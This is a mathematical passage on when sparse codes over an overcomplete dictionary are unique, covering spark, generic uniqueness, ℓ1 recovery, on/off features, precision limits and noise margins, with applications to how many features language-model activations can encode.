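The proof also gives a criterion for judging a single support without using the spark. Assume that the dictionary has no zero columns and that the columns in $S$ are independent. If no other column lies in their span, almost every code on $S$ is unique. If one does, swapping it for a column of $S$ that appears in its expansion leaves the span unchanged, so no code on $S$ is unique. Checking this takes one projection for each column outside $S$, which is practical for a dictionary with 131,072 columns, although choosing a tolerance for rounded entries is a problem, as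 in any rank test. Supports far larger than the spark can also pass.

Lai and colleagues state generic uniqueness for full-spark dictionaries and then for general ones, with the same limit. They suppose that uniqueness fails on a set of positive measure because of one rival support, construct a one-to-one linear map from the coefficients on $S \setminus T$ into the null vectors supported on $S \cup T$, and compare dimensions to get a contradiction. Comparing the spans of $S$ and $T$ directly gives a shorter proof because it doesn't need the map. Davies and Eldar (2010), in *Rank Awareness in Joint Sparse Recovery*, cite a similar earlier result, that for almost all dictionaries with at least $k + 1$ rows, almost all $k$-sparse codes are unique. The version with the spark applies to a given dictionary rather than to almost all dictionaries.

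*The Sparsity Gap*, by Joel Tropp, has the shortest route. For two independent sets of columns $S$ and $T$, it shows that almost no code on $S$ has a counterpart on $T$ exactly when

$$|T| < \mathrm{rank}(A_{S \cup T}).$$

This follows from counting dimensions. The spans of $S$ and $T$ intersect in a space of dimension $|S| + |T| - \mathrm{rank}(A_{S \cup T})$, which is below $|S|$ exactly when the inequality holds. Some vector has codes on both $S$ and $T$ if the two spans intersect, but a typical vector in the span of $S$ has a code on $T$ only if the span of $T$ contains that of $S$, which is much rarer.

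This inequality also applies to sets $T$ larger than $S$, so it gives a lower bound on the number of nonzeros in any alternative to a typical code. If $T$ has at most $\mathrm{spark}(A) - 2$ columns and leaves out some column of $S$, then $S \cup T$ has at least $|T| + 1$ columns, and any $|T| + 1$ columns are independent. The rank therefore exceeds $|T|$, and the inequality rules $T$ out. If $T$ contains all of $S$, a second code on $T$ would differ from the first by a null vector supported on $T$, so $T$ would need at least $\mathrm{spark}(A)$ columns. So for almost every code with at most $\mathrm{spark}(A) - 2$ nonzeros, every other code for the same vector has at least $\mathrm{spark}(A) - 1$. For example, if a code has 600 nonzeros over a full-spark dictionary in 1,000 dimensions, the inequality behind the theorem guarantees only that any other code has at least 401 nonzeros, but for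 almost all coefficients it has at least 1,000.

### Ten exceptional planes in the example dictionary

Even when uniqueness holds generically, a particular code may be an exception. Lai and colleagues state that a code with $k$ nonzeros is unique if and only if no other code for the same vector has $k$ or fewer nonzeros. This nearly restates the definition, and checking it can require testing every set of $k$ columns. The spark reduces the number of sets to test, because the supports of two different codes for the same vector must together contain at least $\mathrm{spark}(A)$ columns.

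In the example dictionary, consider codes with coefficients $(u, v, w)$, all nonzero, on the columns for $t = 0, 2, 4$. They have three nonzeros, which is one more than the theorem allows and equal to the generic limit. A rival uses at most three columns, and the two codes together must use at least five. The rival therefore uses two or three of the columns for $t = 1, 3, 5$ and at most one of the original columns. There are nine ways to choose two new columns and one original column, and one way to choose all three new columns. Each of these ten supports spans a three-dimensional space, which meets the span of the original columns in a plane. The exceptional codes therefore lie on ten planes through the origin in the space of coefficients.

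To get a rival solution that keeps only one of the three original columns, we subtract a multiple of a null vector that cancels the coefficients on the other two. One multiple can cancel both only if those coefficients are in the same ratio as the corresponding entries of the null vector, and this condition defines a plane in the space of the three coefficients.

| Circuit | Null vector | Exceptional coefficients |
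|---|---|---|
| $t = 0,1,2,3,4$ | $(1,-4,6,-4,1)$ | $v = 6u$, $\;w = u$, $\;v = 6w$ |
| $t = 0,1,2,4,5$ | $(3,-10,10,-5,2)$ | $3v = 10u$, $\;3w = -5u$, $\;v = -2w$ |
| $t = 0,2,3,4,5$ | $(1,-10,20,-15,4)$ | $v = -10u$, $\;w = -15u$, $\;3v = 2w$ |

The tenth plane, on which the rival uses $t = 1, 3, 5$, is $v = 5u + w$.

The code $(1,1,2)$ satisfies none of the ten equations, so it is the unique sparsest solution. The code $(1,1,1)$ satisfies $w = u$, so it is not unique. Subtracting the null vector $(1,-4,6,-4,1)$ from it cancels the coefficients at $t = 0$ and $t = 4$ and leaves $(4,-5,4)$ on $t = 1, 2, 3$. Both codes have three nonzeros and give the vector $(3, 6, 20, 72)$.

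If the coefficients can't be negative, we can discard $(4,-5,4)$, which makes $(1,1,1)$ the only sparsest nonnegative code. Zhao (2012), in *Equivalence and Strong Equivalence between Sparsest and Least $\ell_1$-Norm Nonnegative Solutions*, warns that finding the sparsest solution and finding the sparsest nonnegative solution are different problems, and that results for one don't simply carry over to the other. The sign condition still leaves some ties. For example, the code $(1,10,5)$ on $t = 0, 2, 4$, which lies on the tenth plane, gives the same vector, $(16, 40, 120, 400)$, as $(5,10,1)$ on $t = 1, 3, 5$.

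The exceptional planes have measure zero, but this is reassuring only if the coefficients vary continuously. Suppose that each of $u$, $v$ and $w$ is 1, 2 or 3. Of the 27 possible codes, nine satisfy $w = u$ and two more satisfy $3v = 2w$, so 11 have a rival. If features are either present or absent, or come in a few fixed strengths, the generic result gives no assurance and the exceptional planes need checking. Even with continuous coefficients, when a code is unique but very close to one of the planes, a rival code fits almost as well, and noise can make the two hard to tell apart.

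### Random supports

For dictionaries with small circuits, the limit $\mathrm{spark}(A) - 2$ is still a worst case over supports. When $d$ is a power of 4, the identity joined to a Hadamard matrix has spark $2\sqrt{d}$, so generic uniqueness holds on every support of size up to $k = 2\sqrt{d} - 2$. The supports just above that size on which it fails are highly structured, and a random choice of columns is unlikely to be one of them.

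*The Sparsity Gap* has a theorem about this. It concerns dictionaries whose columns have length 1 and whose rows are orthogonal and equally long, with coherence at most $c/\log n$. If we draw a support at random among all those of size $k$, where

$$k \le \frac{c\,d}{\log n},$$

then, except with a probability of order $1/n$, almost every code on it is unique. This $k$ is nearly proportional to the dimension rather than to its square root. The theorem describes large dictionaries and doesn't give a value for the constant $c$, so it can't certify a given support in 64 dimensions. Someone with the support in hand can check directly whether its span contains another column.

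The same work also bounds the overlap between codes, for any independent support. If the coherence is at most $1/\sqrt{d}$ and $k$ is at most $d/3$, then for almost every code on the support, any other code with $k$ nonzeros for the same vector shares at least half of its columns. For the 64-dimensional Hadamard dictionary and $k = 21$, the formula gives at least 12 shared columns out of 21. A person who wants to know which features are active may care about this more than about strict uniqueness, because even if another code exists, it can't replace the whole list of features.

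### Unique codes that ℓ1 minimisation cannot find

The code $(1,1,2)$ on $t = 0, 2, 4$ is unique, yet ℓ1 minimisation can't single it out. The first row of the example dictionary consists of ones, so the coefficients of every code for this vector add up to 4. All its nonnegative codes therefore have the same sum of absolute values, and no code has a smaller one. Besides $(1,0,1,0,2,0)$, they include

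$$\left(1,\ \tfrac14,\ 0,\ \tfrac32,\ 1,\ \tfrac14\right),$$

which has five nonzeros.

Zhao (2013), in *RSP-Based Analysis for Sparsest and Least $\ell_1$-Norm Solutions to Underdetermined Linear Systems*, shows that a given code is the only one with the smallest sum of absolute values if and only if the columns in its support are independent and some combination of the rows of $A$ equals $+1$ where the code is positive and $-1$ where it is negative, and lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$ everywhere else. In the example dictionary, combinations of rows are the values at $t = 0, \dots, 5$ of a polynomial of degree at most three. For positive coefficients on $t = 0, 2, 4$, the polynomial must be $1 + c\,t(t-2)(t-4)$, which equals $1 + 3c$ at $t = 1$ and $1 - 3c$ at $t = 3$. These can't both be below 1. The other sign patterns fail by similar calculations, so no code with this support is the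 only ℓ1 minimiser, although all but those on ten planes are the unique sparsest codes for their signals.

Zhao's condition depends on the signs of the coefficients but not on their sizes. If ℓ1 minimisation fails for one code, it fails for every code with the same support and signs, and these codes fill an orthant. Lai and colleagues prove that for any real dictionary and any $k$ between $d/2$ and $d$, some support with at most $k$ columns has an orthant where ℓ1 minimisation fails. Excluding a set of measure zero was therefore enough to restore uniqueness, but it isn't enough to guarantee that ℓ1 minimisation succeeds.

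ℓ1 minimisation can also find a code that isn't a sparsest one. *On the Performance of Sparse Recovery via L_p-minimization* (2010) considers recovering every code with a given support and sign pattern, using Gaussian dictionaries with almost as many rows as columns. Minimising the number of nonzeros succeeds until $k/n$ reaches about $2/3$, but ℓ1 minimisation succeeds almost up to 1. The support test helps to explain the $2/3$. When the signs are fixed, subtracting a null vector can cancel a coefficient only if the two entries have the same sign, which in a typical null vector happens at about half the positions of $S$. A rival becomes possible when $k/2$ reaches $n - k$, or $k = 2n/3$. Above that ratio, some codes on the support have a rival with no more nonzeros, and ℓ1 minimisation still returns the original code.

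Lai and colleagues came to generic uniqueness through an experiment. They drew Gaussian matrices of size $64 \times 128$ and sparse codes, ran 1,000 trials, and raised the number of nonzeros until both ordinary ℓ1 minimisation and a method they call tail minimisation failed every time. A trial counted as a success if the relative error was below $10^{-6}$. ℓ1 minimisation stopped succeeding far below 32 nonzeros, even though every code with up to 32 nonzeros is unique. Tail minimisation still recovered codes with more than 32 nonzeros.

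Tail minimisation starts from the ℓ1 solution and takes the positions of its $s$ largest entries as a first guess at the support. It then minimises the sum of the absolute values outside those positions, so large coefficients on the guessed support are not penalised. The $s$ largest entries of the new solution give the next guess, and the method stops when successive solutions hardly change. The correct support is a stable point because the true code has no nonzeros outside it and, since the corresponding columns are independent, no other solution has this property. The method requires $s$, which may be unknown for real data. The analysis of when it converges is left to later work, so the experiment shows that the method can find codes with more than 32 nonzeros but does not guarantee that it will find a given one.

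In this setting, one can tell whether a method has found the true code without knowing that code. A Gaussian matrix of this size has spark 65 with probability 1. If the true code has at most 63 nonzeros and its coefficients come from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 every other code has at least 64 nonzeros. A method has therefore found the true code if it returns one with 63 or fewer nonzeros, and has failed if it returns one with 64.

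### Several vectors with the same support

More data can take over from the assumption that the coefficients are typical. Suppose that $l$ vectors have codes on one common support of size $k$, and put the codes side by side as the columns of an $n \times l$ matrix $X$. Let $r$ be the rank of $X$. We observe $Y = AX$ and look for the matrix with the fewest nonzero rows. Davies and Eldar prove that every such $X$ is the unique answer if and only if

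$$k < \frac{\mathrm{spark}(A) - 1 + r}{2}.$$

They credit Chen and Huo with showing that the condition is sufficient when $r$ is the rank of $Y$. They add that $r$ can instead be the rank of $X$ and that the condition is also necessary. For $r = 1$, the condition reduces to the ordinary requirement that $2k$ be below the spark, as it should, since several copies of one vector contain no more information than one copy.

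Sufficiency follows from the count of dimensions used for generic codes. Since $r \le k$, the condition implies that $k$ is below $\mathrm{spark}(A) - 1$, so any $k$ columns are independent and $Y$ also has rank $r$. Suppose that a second matrix of codes has its nonzero rows in a set $T$ of at most $k$ positions. The columns of $Y$ lie in the span of $S$ and in the span of $T$, so the intersection has dimension at least $r$:

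$$r \le |S| + |T| - \mathrm{rank}(A_{S \cup T}).$$

If $S \cup T$ has fewer than $\mathrm{spark}(A)$ columns, those columns are independent and the two matrices of codes coincide. Otherwise the columns have rank at least $\mathrm{spark}(A) - 1$, which gives $r \le 2k - \mathrm{spark}(A) + 1$ and contradicts the condition.

For codes that use three columns of the example dictionary, the condition is $3 < (4 + r)/2$, which requires $r = 3$. Two vectors are not always enough. The codes $(1,1,1)$ and $(0,1,0)$ on $t = 0, 2, 4$ have rank 2, and they give the same two vectors as $(4,-5,4)$ and $(0,1,0)$ on $t = 1, 2, 3$. Adding a third vector, from the code $(1,1,2)$ on $t = 0, 2, 4$, removes the ambiguity.

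When $r = k$, the condition becomes $k < \mathrm{spark}(A) - 1$, so $k$ can be at most $\mathrm{spark}(A) - 2$. This is the same limit as for generic uniqueness, and for the same reason. The vectors now span the same space as the columns of $S$. Another set of at most $k$ columns would have to span it too, which would make some $k + 1$ columns dependent. *Orthogonally weighted $\ell_{2,1}$ regularization for rank-aware joint sparse recovery* (2023) simplifies this case to $k < \mathrm{spark}(A)$, which allows one column too many. At $k = 4$ in the example dictionary, any four columns span four-dimensional space, so four independent vectors have codes on every choice of four columns.

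Full rank also makes the support easy to find. The span of $Y$ equals the span of the columns in $S$, and no other column lies in it, so we can test each dictionary column for membership and keep those that pass. Davies and Eldar describe this as a discrete version of MUSIC, a method from array signal processing. It takes one projection per column instead of a search over supports. They also point out that we can compute the rank of $Y$ from the data, whereas we cannot tell from a single vector whether its coefficients are typical.

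Mishali and Eldar (2008) state the same condition in terms of the Kruskal rank in *Reduce and Boost*. They require the Kruskal rank to be at least $2k - (r - 1)$ and extend the result to infinitely many vectors. They also caution that $r$ isn't known when a dictionary is designed before the data arrive, and that if $r$ may be 1, the requirement goes back to $2k$. For activation vectors, the assumption of a common support is harder to meet, because different inputs usually activate different features. Pooling vectors with different supports enlarges the joint support, which increases the $k$ that the condition has to cover.

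## Counting the features that exact activations can encode

The statement that $d$ dimensions can encode $n$ features leaves out $k$, the number of features active on any one input. The uniqueness theorem limits only $k$. Uniform uniqueness requires a spark above $2k$, and the spark is at most $d + 1$, so $2k$ can be at most $d$. This holds for every dictionary with more columns than dimensions, however many more.

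| Dimensions $d$ | Largest $k$ with every code unique, $d/2$ | Largest $k$ with almost every code unique, $d - 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 768 | 384 | 767 |
| 4,096 | 2,048 | 4,095 |

Both thresholds require full spark, and both are lower for a dictionary with a lower spark. The last column gives the limit for generic uniqueness. The widths 768 and 4,096 are common in language models.

### Unlimited directions on the moment curve

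The table doesn't include the number of columns $n$ because full spark is possible for every $n$. Columns of the form $(1, t, t^2, \dots, t^{d-1})$, one for each of $n$ different real numbers $t$, have full spark by the same Vandermonde determinant argument as the example dictionary. These columns are points on a curve called the moment curve.

Cohen and colleagues use the same columns to show that $d = 2k$ dimensions are enough for every $n$. They warn that the columns are badly conditioned when $n$ is large, so recovering a code from them is numerically unstable; stable decoding needs more dimensions.

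### What the thresholds assume

The theorem treats an activation vector as an exact sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call this linear representation. They distinguish it from linear accessibility, where one inner product per feature is enough to estimate the feature's strength. The spark concerns only linear representation, so the decoder may be any function of the activation vector, including a search through every possible support.

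The decoder also has to know the dictionary, and arithmetic has to be exact.

Finally, the limit of $d/2$ depends on allowing the strengths to be any real numbers. For $d = 768$, any 769 columns are dependent, and splitting a null vector of these columns gives two different codes for one vector, with at most 385 and 384 nonzeros. The coefficients in these codes come from the null vector, so the two codes may never occur if features can't take those strengths.

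### On/off features in one dimension

If every feature is either absent (strength 0) or present (strength 1), one dimension is enough to encode any number of features. Each feature gets one of the weights $1, 2, 4, 8, \dots$, and the activation is the sum of the weights of the active features. For example, an activation of 13 can only be $1 + 4 + 8$, so the first, third and fourth features are active. Every whole number has exactly one binary expansion, so this works for all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features, including the one in which all $n$ are active.

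The spark of this dictionary is only 2, because any two columns in one dimension are parallel. If features could have any strength, even a single active feature would be ambiguous, because an activation of 8 could be the fourth feature at strength 1 or the first at strength 8. Under the theorem, these are two codes for the same vector, but only the first is an on/off code.

This scheme needs $n$ bits of precision because the activation ranges from 0 to $2^n - 1$. For 131,072 features, the activation can have up to 39,457 decimal digits.

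With more dimensions, we can divide the bits among the coordinates. *Gaussian Lower Bounds for Distinct Subset Sums in Higher Dimensions* (Gu, 2026) distributes the features evenly over the coordinates and uses powers of two on each. With 131,072 features in 4,096 dimensions, each coordinate receives 32 features and holds a whole number below $2^{32}$. All 131,072 features can be active at once, which is 64 times the $d/2$ limit for arbitrary strengths. Single-precision floating-point numbers represent every whole number exactly only up to $2^{24}$, so in that format the scheme would hold 24 features per coordinate, or 98,304 in total.

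Other weights can be smaller than powers of two, but not by much. The weights 3, 5, 6 and 7 also give all sixteen subsets different sums, and the largest is 7 instead of 8. In 1956 Paul Erdős asked whether the largest of $n$ such whole numbers must always be at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report a disproof by the AI model GPT-6 Astra, so for large $n$ the saving can exceed any fixed number of bits. But it can't exceed about half of $\log_2 n$. In *New approaches to the Erdős Distinct Subset Sums Problem* (2026), Hasratyan and Ruszinkó give a short proof that the largest weight is at least

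$$2\binom{n-1}{\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor} \approx 0.8 \cdot \frac{2^n}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For 131,072 features, this makes the largest weight at most about 227 times smaller than with powers of two, which removes fewer than eight of its 131,072 bits. The activation still needs at least as many bits as before, because it must take $2^n$ different values. With the weights 3, 5, 6 and 7, it needs one more bit, since it can be as large as 21 rather than 15.

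### The example dictionary with on/off features

An on/off restriction can also help with a dictionary that we didn't design for it. Two different on/off codes differ by a vector whose entries are all $-1$, $0$ or $1$, so they can produce the same activation vector only if the dictionary maps a nonzero vector of that form to zero.

Every null vector of the example dictionary is a combination

$$p\,(1, -4, 6, -4, 1, 0) + q\,(0, 1, -4, 6, -4, 1).$$

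Its first entry is $p$ and its last is $q$, so both would have to be $-1$, $0$ or $1$. The second entry is $q - 4p$, which has absolute value at least 3 unless $p = 0$. The fifth entry, $p - 4q$, is then $-4q$, so $q$ must also be 0. So no such nonzero null vector exists, and all 64 on/off codes give different vectors. With arbitrary strengths, uniqueness is certain only up to $k = 2$.

Restricting features to on/off values helps less with larger sets of points on the moment curve, but it still helps. The entries of $y$ are the sums of the powers $t^0, t^1, \dots, t^{d-1}$ over the active features, so the first entry is the number of active features, $m$. If $m$ is at most $d - 1$, Newton's identities convert the next $m$ entries into the coefficients of the polynomial whose roots are the active values of $t$. Every on/off code with up to $d - 1$ active features is therefore unique among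 on/off codes, for any $n$. Uniqueness can fail with $d$ active features. In four dimensions, for example, the sets $\{0, 4, 7, 11\}$ and $\{1, 2, 9, 10\}$ both give $(4, 22, 186, 1738)$.

The comparison helps explain the factor of two in $d/2$. An active feature contributes two unknown numbers, its $t$ and its strength, if strengths are arbitrary, but only its $t$ if features are on/off.

### Between on/off and arbitrary strengths

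If each feature has a fixed number of possible strengths, one dimension is still enough. For strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3, we can use the weights $1, 4, 16, \dots$ and read the strengths off as digits in base 4. Each feature takes two bits, or more if it has more possible strengths.

This method fails when the whole numbers that serve as strengths have no upper limit. *Sparse Recovery With Integrality Constraints* (2016) proves that for a dictionary with rational entries, allowing all integer strengths leads to the same condition as allowing all real ones, a spark above $2k$. Such a dictionary has a smallest circuit with a rational null vector, and multiplying that vector by a common denominator makes every entry an integer. Splitting the resulting vector gives two codes with integer strengths that produce the same activation.

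Irrational entries avoid the problem, at least in exact arithmetic. Fukshansky, Needell and Sudakov (2018), in *An algebraic perspective on integer sparse recovery*, note that a single real number determines every code with rational strengths if no combination of the weights with rational coefficients is zero unless every coefficient is zero. The number 1 and the square roots of the primes, $1, \sqrt2, \sqrt3, \sqrt5, \dots$, have this property. One dimension then suffices for any number of active features with any rational strengths. But different codes can give very close values. Seventeen units of the first feature give 17, while twelve units of the second give about 16.97. Larger strengths produce pairs that are arbitrarily close.

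When arithmetic is exact, only features whose strengths vary continuously increase the number of dimensions needed. *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing* (2011) shows this for long random codes with independent entries. Each entry comes from a continuous distribution with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise from a discrete one, which may include zero. The smallest number of dimensions per feature that permits recovery with almost no errors is then $\gamma$. If each of 131,072 features has a continuously varying strength with probability $1/2{,}048$, about 64 such features are active on average, and about 64 dimensions are enough in this idealised setting. Other features can also switch on at fixed strengths without requiring more dimensions. This agrees with generic uniqueness, where a typical code with $k$ nonzeros needs only $k + 1$ dimensions.

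### Precision in the dictionary

Computers store both the columns and the activations with a limited number of bits. For moment-curve columns with whole numbers $t$ up to 131,071 in 768 dimensions, the largest entry has about 13,000 bits, but modular arithmetic reduces this to 17. Since 131,071 is prime, we can replace every entry by its remainder modulo 131,071, use all 131,071 possible values of $t$, and add the column $(0, \dots, 0, 1)$. The resulting 131,072 columns have full spark modulo the prime and therefore over the reals.

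With very coarse entries, full spark does limit $n$. Fukshansky and colleagues prove that if all entries are whole numbers between $-K$ and $K$, and $d \ge 3$, then full spark requires

$$n \le (2K^2 + 2)(d - 1) + 1.$$

To prove this, suppose there are more columns than that. If $d$ of them have a zero in the first coordinate, they lie in a hyperplane and are dependent, and the same is true for the second coordinate. Otherwise, more than $2K^2(d - 1)$ columns are nonzero in both coordinates. After we flip signs to make the first coordinate positive, the first two coordinates can take only $2K^2$ combinations of values, so at least $d$ columns share one. Those columns all lie in the $(d - 1)$-dimensional space spanned by a single vector and the remaining $d - 2$ coordinate directions, so they are dependent too.

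In 768 dimensions, the bound is 3,069 columns for entries of $-1$, $0$ and $1$, and about 24.7 million for integer entries up to 127 in absolute value. A dictionary that has more columns than the bound allows can't have full spark, but its spark may still be large enough for the $k$ of interest.

### Precision in the activations

Suppose that a decoder can distinguish $2^b$ values in each coordinate of an activation vector. It can then distinguish at most $2^{bd}$ vectors. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose $k$ active features out of $n$, and each choice needs its own vector, so

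$$\log_2 \binom{n}{k} \le bd.$$

With $n = 131{,}072$ and $k = 64$, the left side is about 792 bits. In 768 dimensions, this is just over one bit per coordinate, so precision is not the main obstacle in this case. The requirement grows with the number of active features.

| Active features $k$, out of 131,072 | Bits to name the active set | Bits per coordinate, $d = 768$ | Bits per coordinate, $d = 4{,}096$ |
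|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 792 | 1.03 | 0.19 |
| 384 | 3,779 | 4.9 | 0.92 |
| 2,048 | 15,213 | 19.8 | 3.7 |

Unlike the uniqueness theorem, this count does limit $n$. Since $\binom{n}{k}$ is at least $(n/k)^k$, the inequality implies

$$n \le k \cdot 2^{bd/k}.$$

With eight bits per coordinate in 768 dimensions, $n$ can be at most $2^{102}$ when 64 features are active, which hardly restricts anything. With 384 active features, $n$ can be at most about 25 million. The limit falls quickly as $k$ rises because the same number of bits has to identify more active features.

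These figures cover only which features are active. If each active feature also has one of $2^s$ strengths, the vector must encode another $ks$ bits. For 64 active features with eight-bit strengths, that adds 512 bits and brings the total to 1,304.

The inequality applies to every encoding, so we can't tell from it whether an encoding that adds feature directions can come close to the limit. Assigning each feature a different power of two reaches the limit exactly when any set of $n$ on/off features may be active, because there are $2^n$ sets and $2^n$ possible sums. When at most 64 of 131,072 features are active, this encoding still needs 131,072 bits, although the inequality requires only 792.

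Smaller weights can do much better. Costa, Dalai and Della Fiore (2021), in *Variations on the Erdős distinct-sums problem*, study this case with radio transmitters in mind. Each transmitter either sends its own pulse or stays silent, and a base station has to work out from the sum who is sending. For $\lambda$ below $1/3$, they prove that one-dimensional whole-number weights exist, of size at most

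$$\lambda^3 n^2 \cdot 2^{f(\lambda) n}, \qquad f(\lambda) = -2\lambda \log_2 \lambda - (1 - 2\lambda)\log_2(1 - 2\lambda),$$

for which all sets of at most $\lambda n$ features have different sums. For 64 features out of 131,072, the largest weight has about 1,594 bits and the sum at most about 1,600, roughly twice what the count requires. The factor of two arises because the proof has to prevent a coincidence for every pair of sets, and the number of pairs is about the square of the number of sets. Costa and colleagues have no lower bound better than counting when $\lambda$ is below $1/2$, so their results leave the gap open.

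In 768 dimensions, a random dictionary with small whole-number entries almost always gives each set of at most 64 active on/off features its own activation vector, which is the sum of those features' columns. Suppose each entry is drawn independently and uniformly from 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. For any two different sets, some feature belongs to only one of them. Once the other columns are fixed, the two sums are equal only if this feature's column equals one particular vector, which has probability at most $5^{-768}$, or about $2^{-1783}$. There are fewer than $2^{1584}$ pairs of sets, so the probability that any pair has equal sums is below $2^{-199}$. Each coordinate of an activation vector is a whole number from 0 to 256 and takes about eight bits to store, so the vector takes about 6,148 bits. This is nearly eight times the counting limit but well within ordinary computer formats. The proof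 does not provide a quick way to find the active set from its vector.

### What the theorem supports

The theorem and the moment curve together imply that, for every $n$, there are $n$ directions in $d$ dimensions such that no two different codes with at most $d/2$ nonzeros give the same vector. If $n > d$ and the dictionary has full spark, almost every code with at most $d - 1$ nonzeros is the unique sparsest code of its vector.

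They don't support the claim that $d$ dimensions can hold more than $d$ features that are all active with independently varying strengths. The codes for $n > d$ such features fill an $n$-dimensional space, so a linear map into $d$ dimensions must send some of them to the same vector. The powers-of-two scheme avoids such collisions only because its features are either on or off.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the number of features $n$ has no upper limit, so the theorem does not imply that $n$ grows exponentially with $d$. An exponential limit requires a further assumption, such as finite precision or, as in the results of Garg and colleagues, linear readout.

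Claims about a particular network need evidence from that network. The moment curve proves that good dictionaries exist, but a trained one may contain small circuits like the "red square" triple. Finding more than $d/2$ active features on some input is consistent with the theorem, because the code for that input may be one of the many that are unique above the threshold, or the features may not take arbitrary strengths.

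## Allowing for noise and linear readout

The uniqueness theorem guarantees that different sparse codes produce different activation vectors, but those vectors can be so close that errors in the activations make them impossible to tell apart. A neuron in the next layer also computes just one inner product with the activation vector, so it can make little use of a feature that can be found only by a long search through supports.

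### Independent columns that are almost dependent

Suppose a matrix has three columns in the plane. The first two have length 1 and are at an angle of 0.001 radians, and the third is at right angles to the first. No two are parallel, so the spark is 3 and every code with one nonzero entry is unique. But the first two columns are only about 0.001 apart. If one of these two features is active with coefficient 1, an error of 0.0005 in $y$ can make it impossible to tell which one it was.

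Larger sets of columns can come much closer to dependence than any pair does. Scale the six columns of the example dictionary to length 1 and compare

$$0.08\,a_3 + a_5 \quad \text{with} \quad 0.55\,a_4 + 0.53\,a_6.$$

To two decimals, both vectors are $(0.02,\ 0.08,\ 0.28,\ 1.04)$. They are about 0.0007 apart, while their codes are 1.26 apart and have no column in common. The spark is 5, so by the theorem each code is the unique sparsest code of its vector.

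For columns $(1, t, t^2, t^3)$ scaled to length 1, the smallest singular value falls quickly as $t$ grows:

| Values of $t$ | Smallest singular value |
|---|---|
| 4, 5 | 0.037 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.033 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.00054 |
| 10, 11, 12, 13 | 0.00000056 |

One might hope to avoid this by keeping all values of $t$ between $-1$ and $1$, but then adding columns forces them closer together. Suppose that neighbouring values are $h$ apart, and combine $d$ neighbouring columns with alternating binomial coefficients. This takes a $(d-1)$th difference, which cancels every coordinate except the last and leaves $(d-1)!\,h^{d-1}$ there. The smallest singular value of these $d$ columns is therefore at most

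$$\frac{(d-1)!\; h^{d-1}}{\sqrt{\binom{2d-2}{d-1}}},$$

and this remains true after scaling the columns to length 1. With 101 columns and $h = 0.02$, the bound is about $10^{-5}$ in four dimensions, $10^{-10}$ in eight and $3 \times 10^{-18}$ in sixteen. The sixteen-dimensional dictionary has full spark, so every code with up to eight nonzeros is unique, yet double-precision arithmetic can't separate some of these codes. This is the numerical instability behind the warning of Cohen and colleagues about using the moment curve with large $n$.

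### A margin in place of independence

Uniform uniqueness requires every $2k$ columns to be independent. To allow for errors, we ask for a margin $\gamma > 0$ such that

$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma \|v\| \quad \text{for every } 2k\text{-sparse } v.$$

The largest possible margin $\gamma$ is the smallest singular value among all submatrices of $2k$ columns. It is positive exactly when the spark exceeds $2k$, so only the size of the margin adds anything to the theorem. Unlike the spark, the margin depends on the lengths of the columns, so we scale them to length 1.

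Suppose that $x$ and $z$ are $k$-sparse codes that both fit $y$ within error $\varepsilon$. Their difference is $2k$-sparse, and the triangle inequality gives

$$\gamma \|x - z\| \le \|Ax - Az\| \le \|Ax - y\| + \|y - Az\| \le 2\varepsilon.$$

Hence

$$\|x - z\| \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, this reduces to the uniqueness theorem. No smaller bound holds in general. If $v$ is a $2k$-sparse vector with $\|Av\| = \gamma\|v\|$, we can write $v = x - z$ with $x$ and $z$ both $k$-sparse and put $y$ halfway between $Ax$ and $Az$. Then $x$ and $z$ both fit $y$ to within $\varepsilon = \gamma\|v\|/2$, and they are exactly $2\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart.

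By the same bound, if $x$ has $k$ nonzeros, each larger than $2\varepsilon/\gamma$ in absolute value, then $z$ is also nonzero at those positions, so the two codes have the same support. For the example dictionary with unit columns, $2/\gamma$ is about 54 at $k = 1$ and about 3,700 at $k = 2$, so an error of 0.0001 in $y$ can leave an uncertainty of 0.37 in the code when $k = 2$.

In a full-spark dictionary, the vectors with codes of fewer than $d$ nonzeros lie in finitely many proper subspaces. Random noise almost always moves $y$ out of all of them, so the sparsest exact code then has $d$ nonzeros. Decoders therefore usually look for the sparsest code that fits $y$ within a tolerance. *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations* proves an error bound for this approach for every $k$ below half the spark. Earlier work had covered only $k < (1 + 1/\mu)/2$, where $\mu$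 is the coherence. For a full-spark dictionary of 1,000 columns in 500 dimensions with $\mu = 1/\sqrt{500}$, the new result extends the range from $k \le 11$ to $k \le 250$.

The abstract concludes that all unique sparse decompositions are "stably recoverable". This is true in the sense that the error is at most proportional to the noise, but the constant of proportionality exceeds $10^{17}$ for the sixteen-dimensional dictionary above at $k = 8$.

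### The dimensions that a margin requires

For exact uniqueness, $2k$ dimensions are enough for any $n$, but keeping a fixed margin as $n$ grows requires more. Cohen and colleagues use the restricted isometry property, under which $\|Av\|$ lies between $(1 - \delta)\|v\|$ and $(1 + \delta)\|v\|$ for every sufficiently sparse $v$. For $2k$-sparse vectors, the lower bound gives a margin of $1 - \delta$. Suitably scaled random matrices have the property with high probability once $d$ is at least a constant times $k \log(n/k)$, and if $\delta$ is small enough, ℓ1 minimisation then recovers the codes stably. For fixed $k$, the number of features can therefore grow exponentially with $d$. Unlike in the exact case, it is limited for a given $d$, because a margin of $\gamma$ keeps unit columns at least $\gamma\sqrt2$ apart, and at most $(1 + \sqrt2/\gamma)^d$ such points fit on the sphere. The exact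 constant in front of $k\log(n/k)$ is not known in general, so *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) uses $k \ln(n/k)$ as a unit for measuring dimensions, and such comparisons give only orders of magnitude.

### Reading a feature with one inner product

ℓ1 minimisation is still an optimisation problem that a decoder has to solve afresh for each $y$. Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions a network needs if every feature must be linearly accessible. On top of the linear representation $y = Ax$, each feature $i$ then needs a fixed probe vector $b_i$ whose inner product with $y$ is close to $x_i$. That inner product is

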